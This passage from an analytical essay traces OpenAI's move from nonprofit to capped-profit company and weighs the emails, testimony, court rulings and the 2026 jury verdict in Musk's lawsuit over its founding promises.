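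His later messages support this account of why he left. In November 2018 he told Gabe Newell, whose company Valve makes Dota, that he had "lost confidence" that OpenAI could find the resources to be a counterweight to Google. On 26 December he wrote to the other founders, "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it." A charity could not have raised that much, and in these messages he does not ask OpenAI to remain one. He still kept some connection with the charity. The court found that he had agreed to "continue to donate and advise", and he paid just under $10 million more, for OpenAI's office. In late March Zilis reminded him that he was still technically a director because he had not sent a resignation email.

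Musk's departure made it much easier to create a for-profit. Nobody had to settle how much control he would get anymore, and Brockman could tell himself that they were no longer taking the nonprofit from Musk, since he had left it and told them to raise billions. That reasoning didn't account for the other people who had donated.

In March 2018 Altman told Microsoft about plans for a "new commercial venture" that would sell hardware and services for training AI. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wondered in an internal message whether OpenAI's big donors knew. He could not imagine that they had funded an open effort to gather talent so that OpenAI could "build a closed, for profit thing on its back". Scott stated the donors' grievance better than the founders did in any of their own messages from that year. Microsoft nevertheless invested $1 billion in the for-profit in 2019.

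### Returns with a limit

By 25 March 2018 Altman had a new idea, which Zilis described to Musk. Four or five large companies would invest, and their returns would be "capped at 50x" their investment if OpenAI ever built an AGI that made money. Zilis wrote that the companies seemed willing to invest "just for access reasons", presumably access to the technology. In April Altman confirmed to her that he wanted to sell "equity that has a fixed maximum return" through an unusual subsidiary. He expected much of the first money to come from Reid Hoffman.

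Few investments ever return fifty times the original amount, so in most outcomes the limit would not have reduced the investors' share of the profits. If OpenAI built AGI and made enormous profits, the excess would go to the nonprofit. This preserved some of Altman's first idea, from May 2015, that the technology should belong to the world, but the investors would first receive fifty times their money.

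On 31 August 2018 Altman sent Musk a term sheet, which summarized the conditions for investors in a partnership called OpenAI LP. At the top was a warning, in a purple box, that investors might lose everything they put in. According to the warning, it would be "wise to view any investment" in the partnership "in the spirit of a donation", because nobody could be sure what use money would be once AGI existed.

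The term sheet kept two features of the nonprofit. OpenAI's duty to its mission would take precedence over any obligation to make a profit, and it could put all its cash back into research without owing the investors anything. The nonprofit's directors would also owe their duties "exclusively to the Nonprofit", which is close to what Brockman had asked for in January. Altman wrote that he did not expect to take any shares because he liked being "completely unconflicted", though he might want some if OpenAI built something valuable that was not AGI.

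The main thing the founders gave up was the ban on private gain. Unlike donors, who get nothing back, these investors could become very rich, even if they invested in a charitable spirit. The warning would also make it harder for disappointed investors to complain. The board was legally independent, but investors could still gain influence if OpenAI had to keep going back to them for more money.

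Birchall, who received the term sheet from Zilis, called it a "pretty plain vanilla for-profit structure" and thought it would be hard to reconcile with the story of a "noble cause for humanity". He was right that investors would care about their returns, but unlike an ordinary company, OpenAI would tell them that it might never make a profit and had no obligation to try. Musk did not reply to Altman.

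On 11 March 2019 OpenAI announced the partnership as a "capped-profit" company controlled by the nonprofit's board. The first investors could make at most 100 times their money.

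## What the founders and the court said about the founding, 2024–2026

Musk first sued in 2024, five years after OpenAI announced its for-profit arm. The case depended largely on what the other founders had promised him, so lawyers questioned them under oath about their choice of a nonprofit, which they had barely explained at the time.

### The two accounts

Musk says Altman and Brockman pretended to share his fears about AI so that he would fund the laboratory. He says they promised to put people ahead of profit, knowing that he was donating on that condition, and then used his money to build a business. According to the January 2026 ruling published by FindLaw, he testified before the trial that he had donated on the condition that OpenAI be open source and remain a nonprofit.

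OpenAI's lawyers answered that nobody had promised it would remain a nonprofit forever, Ortutay reported. They said that by 2017 Musk wanted a for-profit too, and that the talks failed only because he could not control it. They also pointed to a February 2025 letter in which he and other buyers offered about $97.4 billion for all of OpenAI's assets. At the time, Musk was asking the court to stop the nonprofit from transferring those assets to anyone.

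Both accounts could be partly true. Musk may have believed in 2015 that he was paying for a permanent charity and then wanted to own most of a company two years later.

Musk's main claim was that OpenAI had broken a charitable trust. A donor creates such a trust by handing over property for a charitable purpose and showing an intention to create a trust. A gift can create one if it is for something specific, such as medical research, but not if it is for the charity's general use. OpenAI argued in its October 2025 motion that Musk's donations were for general use. It added that, strictly speaking, he had given OpenAI no cash, because the money had passed through YC and donor-advised funds.

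The court therefore focused more on what the founders had promised than on why they wanted a nonprofit. Altman could have had good reasons for choosing a nonprofit without promising Musk anything, or he could have promised one only to get Musk's money.

Musk had no document setting conditions on his gifts. At a hearing in early 2025, Judge Gonzalez Rogers asked why he had given tens of millions of dollars without a written contract, and his lawyer, Toberoff, replied that Musk's relationship with Altman was "built on trust", according to Fortune (2025). Musk had already worried in October 2015 about the project going wrong, and he could have asked for a written condition even if he trusted Altman.

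Musk's lawyers had to rely on emails instead. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025) lists seven exchanges from 2015 to 2017 that they offered as proof. Five predate 2017, and in the judge's summaries only one of those, Altman's plan of June 2015, mentions a nonprofit. Musk's only words in that exchange, as she quotes it, were "Agree on all." The other four show that he feared DeepMind, wanted power over AI spread widely and approved of OpenAI's aims, but not that he attached a condition to a gift.

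Gonzalez Rogers called the emails "highly suggestive" and rejected OpenAI's argument that there was no evidence of its leaders seeking donations on these terms. But she noted signs that Musk had considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit himself, and called his chance of winning on this claim "a toss-up".

An earlier California case, which she later cited in Musk's favour, involved a clearer condition. A donor paid for a professorship in heart and chest surgery at UCLA, on terms that would move the money to another medical school if the university did not meet them. Musk wrote nothing comparable in the published emails.

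### How each side quoted Brockman's journal

In a January 2026 filing, Musk's lawyers quoted Brockman's admission that Musk could correctly accuse him and Sutskever of dishonesty about "still wanting to do the for profit". They ended the quotation before the words "just without him", which follow in Brockman's notes, which OpenAI then published.

Leaving out those three words makes it seem that Brockman hid from Musk that he wanted a for-profit at all. In full, he was admitting to hiding that he still wanted one and hoped to leave Musk out of it. That is hardly flattering, but it supports the accusation of a broken promise less well.

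OpenAI accused Musk of cherry-picking and published a post with long passages from Brockman's journal. The post left out the September 2017 entry in which Brockman asked what would take him "to $1B", and the November entry in which he wrote that it "would be nice to be making the billions". Gonzalez Rogers had quoted both the day before. Someone who read only the post would learn about Brockman's scruples but not about his interest in getting rich, though OpenAI could say that it was only restoring the context of the passages in Musk's filing.

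### The sworn testimony

Musk testified that he wanted a nonprofit because he wanted the opposite of Google and because he thought people seeking profit could not be trusted with AI. The first reason matches his "Freemind" email of November 2015, but the second hardly appears in his messages of that year, apart from the public announcement he drafted. He also made xAI a public benefit corporation when he founded it in March 2023, the kind of company he and the others had discussed in 2017.

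OpenAI's lead trial lawyer, William Savitt, asked Musk about his 2015 emails on whether an ordinary for-profit would be better, and about the tax deductions he took for his gifts. Musk said the questions were "designed to trick me essentially" and that any simple answer would mislead the jury. The judge then asked him whether it was true or false that OpenAI was formed as a nonprofit in December 2015, and he agreed that it was.

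He had some reason to resist a simple answer, since in an email on 20 November 2015 he had suggested a C corp with a nonprofit beside it. But even on the most generous reading, that email does not fit his testimony that his donations were conditional on OpenAI remaining a nonprofit. Someone with that condition in mind would be unlikely to propose an ordinary company three weeks before the launch.

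Altman testified that one reason for founding OpenAI was to keep any one person from controlling AGI, but he never gave this reason in his published messages from 2015. Wang reports that he also said he almost did not start OpenAI because Google was so far ahead. His email of 25 May 2015 confirms that he was thinking about Google, but in it he sounded more hopeful and predicted that many of the best researchers would join. People asking for support often leave out their doubts, so the email's hopeful tone does not show that his later account is false.

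In 2015, the reason Altman gave for a nonprofit was that the technology should belong to the world. Wang's account of Altman's testimony to the jury does not mention this reason. Repeating it in 2026 would have been awkward, because investors owned much of the business by then.

Jurors also saw an exchange from late 2022, when Musk read that Microsoft might invest more in OpenAI. He texted Altman that this was a "bait and switch" and that he had provided almost all the funding. Musk had in fact given less than a third of the donations OpenAI received between 2016 and 2020. Altman answered, "I agree this feels bad," and pointed out that Musk had declined OpenAI's offer of shares. Altman's answer, which did not mention a promise, could be an admission that he had broken one or an attempt to calm Musk.

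Brockman told the jury that the nonprofit mission had given OpenAI the moral high ground over DeepMind. This agrees fairly well with his "neutral group" email of November 2015, which also described what the mission did for OpenAI. But his testimony is weaker evidence of why anyone chose the legal form, because Altman had proposed a nonprofit to Musk weeks before the July 2015 dinner at which the four founders discussed the laboratory.

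Sutskever testified that nobody had ever promised that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit, but he could only know about promises made in front of him or reported to him. None of his published messages from 2015 discusses the choice of form. The earliest evidence to check his testimony against is from September 2017, when he had "no opinion" on whether the nonprofit should survive, which is consistent with what he told the court. According to Fortune (2026), he also testified that Musk's push for a controlling stake "just felt aggressive to me", but that concerns the quarrel of 2017 rather than the founding.

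Zilis is an even less useful source on the founding. Her published messages about OpenAI's structure begin in 2017, so her later statements can't be compared with any from 2015. She was also briefly a plaintiff alongside Musk, whose lawyers added her to the case in November 2024.

### The ruling of January 2026

OpenAI asked Gonzalez Rogers to decide the case without a trial. At the hearing on 7 January she said there was "plenty of evidence" that OpenAI's leaders had given assurances about keeping the nonprofit, according to Reuters' *Musk lawsuit over OpenAI for-profit conversion can head to trial* (2026). On 15 January she refused the request in writing.

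The judge had to decide only whether a reasonable jury could agree with Musk, and the law required her to read the evidence in his favour. She found real disputes about whether he had attached terms to his gifts, whether he had relied on what Altman and Brockman told him, and when he should have realised something was wrong.

OpenAI had argued that Musk could not turn its general mission into a special condition on his donations. The judge disagreed, because a gift to a research hospital "to support medical research" can create a trust even though the hospital already does medical research. In her view, a donor could likewise give money to an open-source nonprofit on the condition that it stay one. She also held that Musk had not lost his right to sue by giving through intermediaries, since they had passed the money on as he advised.

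Her ruling is a poor guide to the founding. She wrote that "after months of discussion" the founders concluded that "someone other than Google" should develop AGI. That phrase comes from Altman's first email to Musk, so the discussion started with that idea. She also wrote that the founders "agreed" that safety should be a first-class requirement and that a foundation would own the technology. She was quoting Altman's plan of 24 June 2015, which he sent before the July dinner and which Musk accepted in three words.

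She also repeated two shortened quotations. In her account, Musk "insisted throughout" the 2017 talks that OpenAI remain a "philanthropic endeavor", but she left out what he said about a B-corp or C-corp on the September call. She also omitted "when applicable" from the end of the 2015 certificate's promise to seek to open-source technology, though she had included those words in her March 2025 order.

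The judge's account makes the founders sound more united and more firmly committed than their emails do. That was not improper, since the ruling had to read the evidence in Musk's favour, and she described the facts as largely undisputed.

### The verdict and the appeal

The trial lasted three weeks. On 18 May the nine jurors deliberated for less than two hours and did not get past the first question on the verdict form, according to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). They found that Musk had brought his claims for breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment too late. His claim that Microsoft had helped OpenAI break the trust failed for the same reason.

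Musk had three years to sue for breach of the alleged trust. He filed the federal case in August 2024, so he needed to show that he had not discovered the breach, and could not reasonably have done so, before August 2021. He argued that OpenAI changed gradually, and that the breach was not complete, or at least not clear to him, until Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023 led OpenAI to remove the limits on investors' profits. OpenAI replied that he had stopped his direct donations in 2017 and that it had created the for-profit in 2019.

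Musk's own testimony had made his position harder to defend. Before the trial he said he had begun to suspect in 2017 that he was being "swindled". On the stand he said he knew about the early for-profit talks but that Altman had reassured him, according to The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). He described three phases: enthusiasm, then a loss of confidence in the other founders, and finally the conviction in late 2022 that they were betraying their promise. The time limit can start once a person has good reason to investigate, even if, as is believable here, suspicion takes years to become certainty. Altman had sent Musk the terms of the for-profit in August 2018.

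The jury was only advisory, so Gonzalez Rogers was free to decide differently. She was already hearing evidence on what Musk might recover, and his expert had spent an hour tracing $134 billion of OpenAI's value to Musk's donations, when the clerk interrupted with news of the verdict. She accepted it at once. Goldman (2026) reports in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* that she said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the finding and that she had been "prepared to dismiss on the spot".

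Neither the judge nor the jurors decided whether a charitable trust had ever existed or whether anyone had breached it. The law scholars Murray and Andhov (2026) made this point the next day in *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*. The jurors could have answered their question from events between 2017 and 2021, without forming a view on why the founders chose a nonprofit in 2015.

Both sides claimed more than the jury had found. Savitt said the jury had found that Musk's stories were "stories, not facts", but this was true only of Musk's argument that he had sued in time, which the jurors rejected. The jury also had not found that Altman and Brockman enriched themselves by stealing a charity, though Musk wrote that there was "no question" they had and that the only question was when.

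Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California, and called the verdict a "calendar technicality", according to The Decoder (2026). His trial lawyer, Steven Molo, also said he planned to appeal. Gonzalez Rogers suggested that an appeal would be difficult because the timing was a question of fact, and appeals courts seldom overturn factual findings. It is unclear whether Musk had filed the appeal by December 2026, or how far it had progressed.

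### Other readings of the correspondence

Gonzalez Rogers gave the most sympathetic outside reading of the emails in March 2025, when she wrote that they conveyed the "altruistic motives of OpenAI's early days". The best evidence that the concern was sincere is that Altman and Musk wrote privately to each other about the dangers of AI months before they had a public to impress. But Altman hoped to get support from Musk, who was rich and already afraid of AI, so he had reason to write much the same emails whether or not he was worried himself. This objection doesn't apply to Musk, who was being asked for the money and had little to gain by feigning concern to Altman.

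Axios put more weight on rivalry, writing that Altman and Musk founded OpenAI in large part to build AGI before Google and Hassabis could. Altman's first email and Musk's distress about DeepMind in 2016 support this view, and Altman's testimony that Google's lead almost stopped him from starting adds a little more support. Rivalry explains why they wanted a laboratory, but it doesn't explain why they made it a charity even though Altman ran one of the best-known start-up investors in the world.

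The analyst Ben Thompson suggested in 2015 that the launch announcement was a kind of recruiting advertisement. The emails later supported him. Musk wrote privately that the announcement was meant to attract talent, and Sutskever defended openness as a way to do the same. Both men, however, were writing about what OpenAI told people or published, not about its nonprofit structure. When Altman first suggested a nonprofit, he treated it as a disadvantage in hiring.

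The charge of personal ambition has come mainly from the two sides' lawyers, who are not neutral. Toberoff, for Musk, said that Altman took Musk's gifts "knowing full well they had to be used for the public's benefit" and not to enrich himself. Savitt, for OpenAI, called the lawsuit "a hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor". The best evidence of financial ambition is Brockman's 2017 question about how to reach $1 billion, and the best evidence of a wish for power is Musk's demand that year for a majority of the new company. In 2015 the same men had signed up to an organisation that could never issue shares, which suggests they were not then hoping to get rich from it.

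A desire for influence is harder to rule out as a motive. Altman put himself on the governing board in every version of his plan, and Musk sat on the first board. But someone had to serve on the board, and in June 2015 Altman proposed sharing power with four other people.
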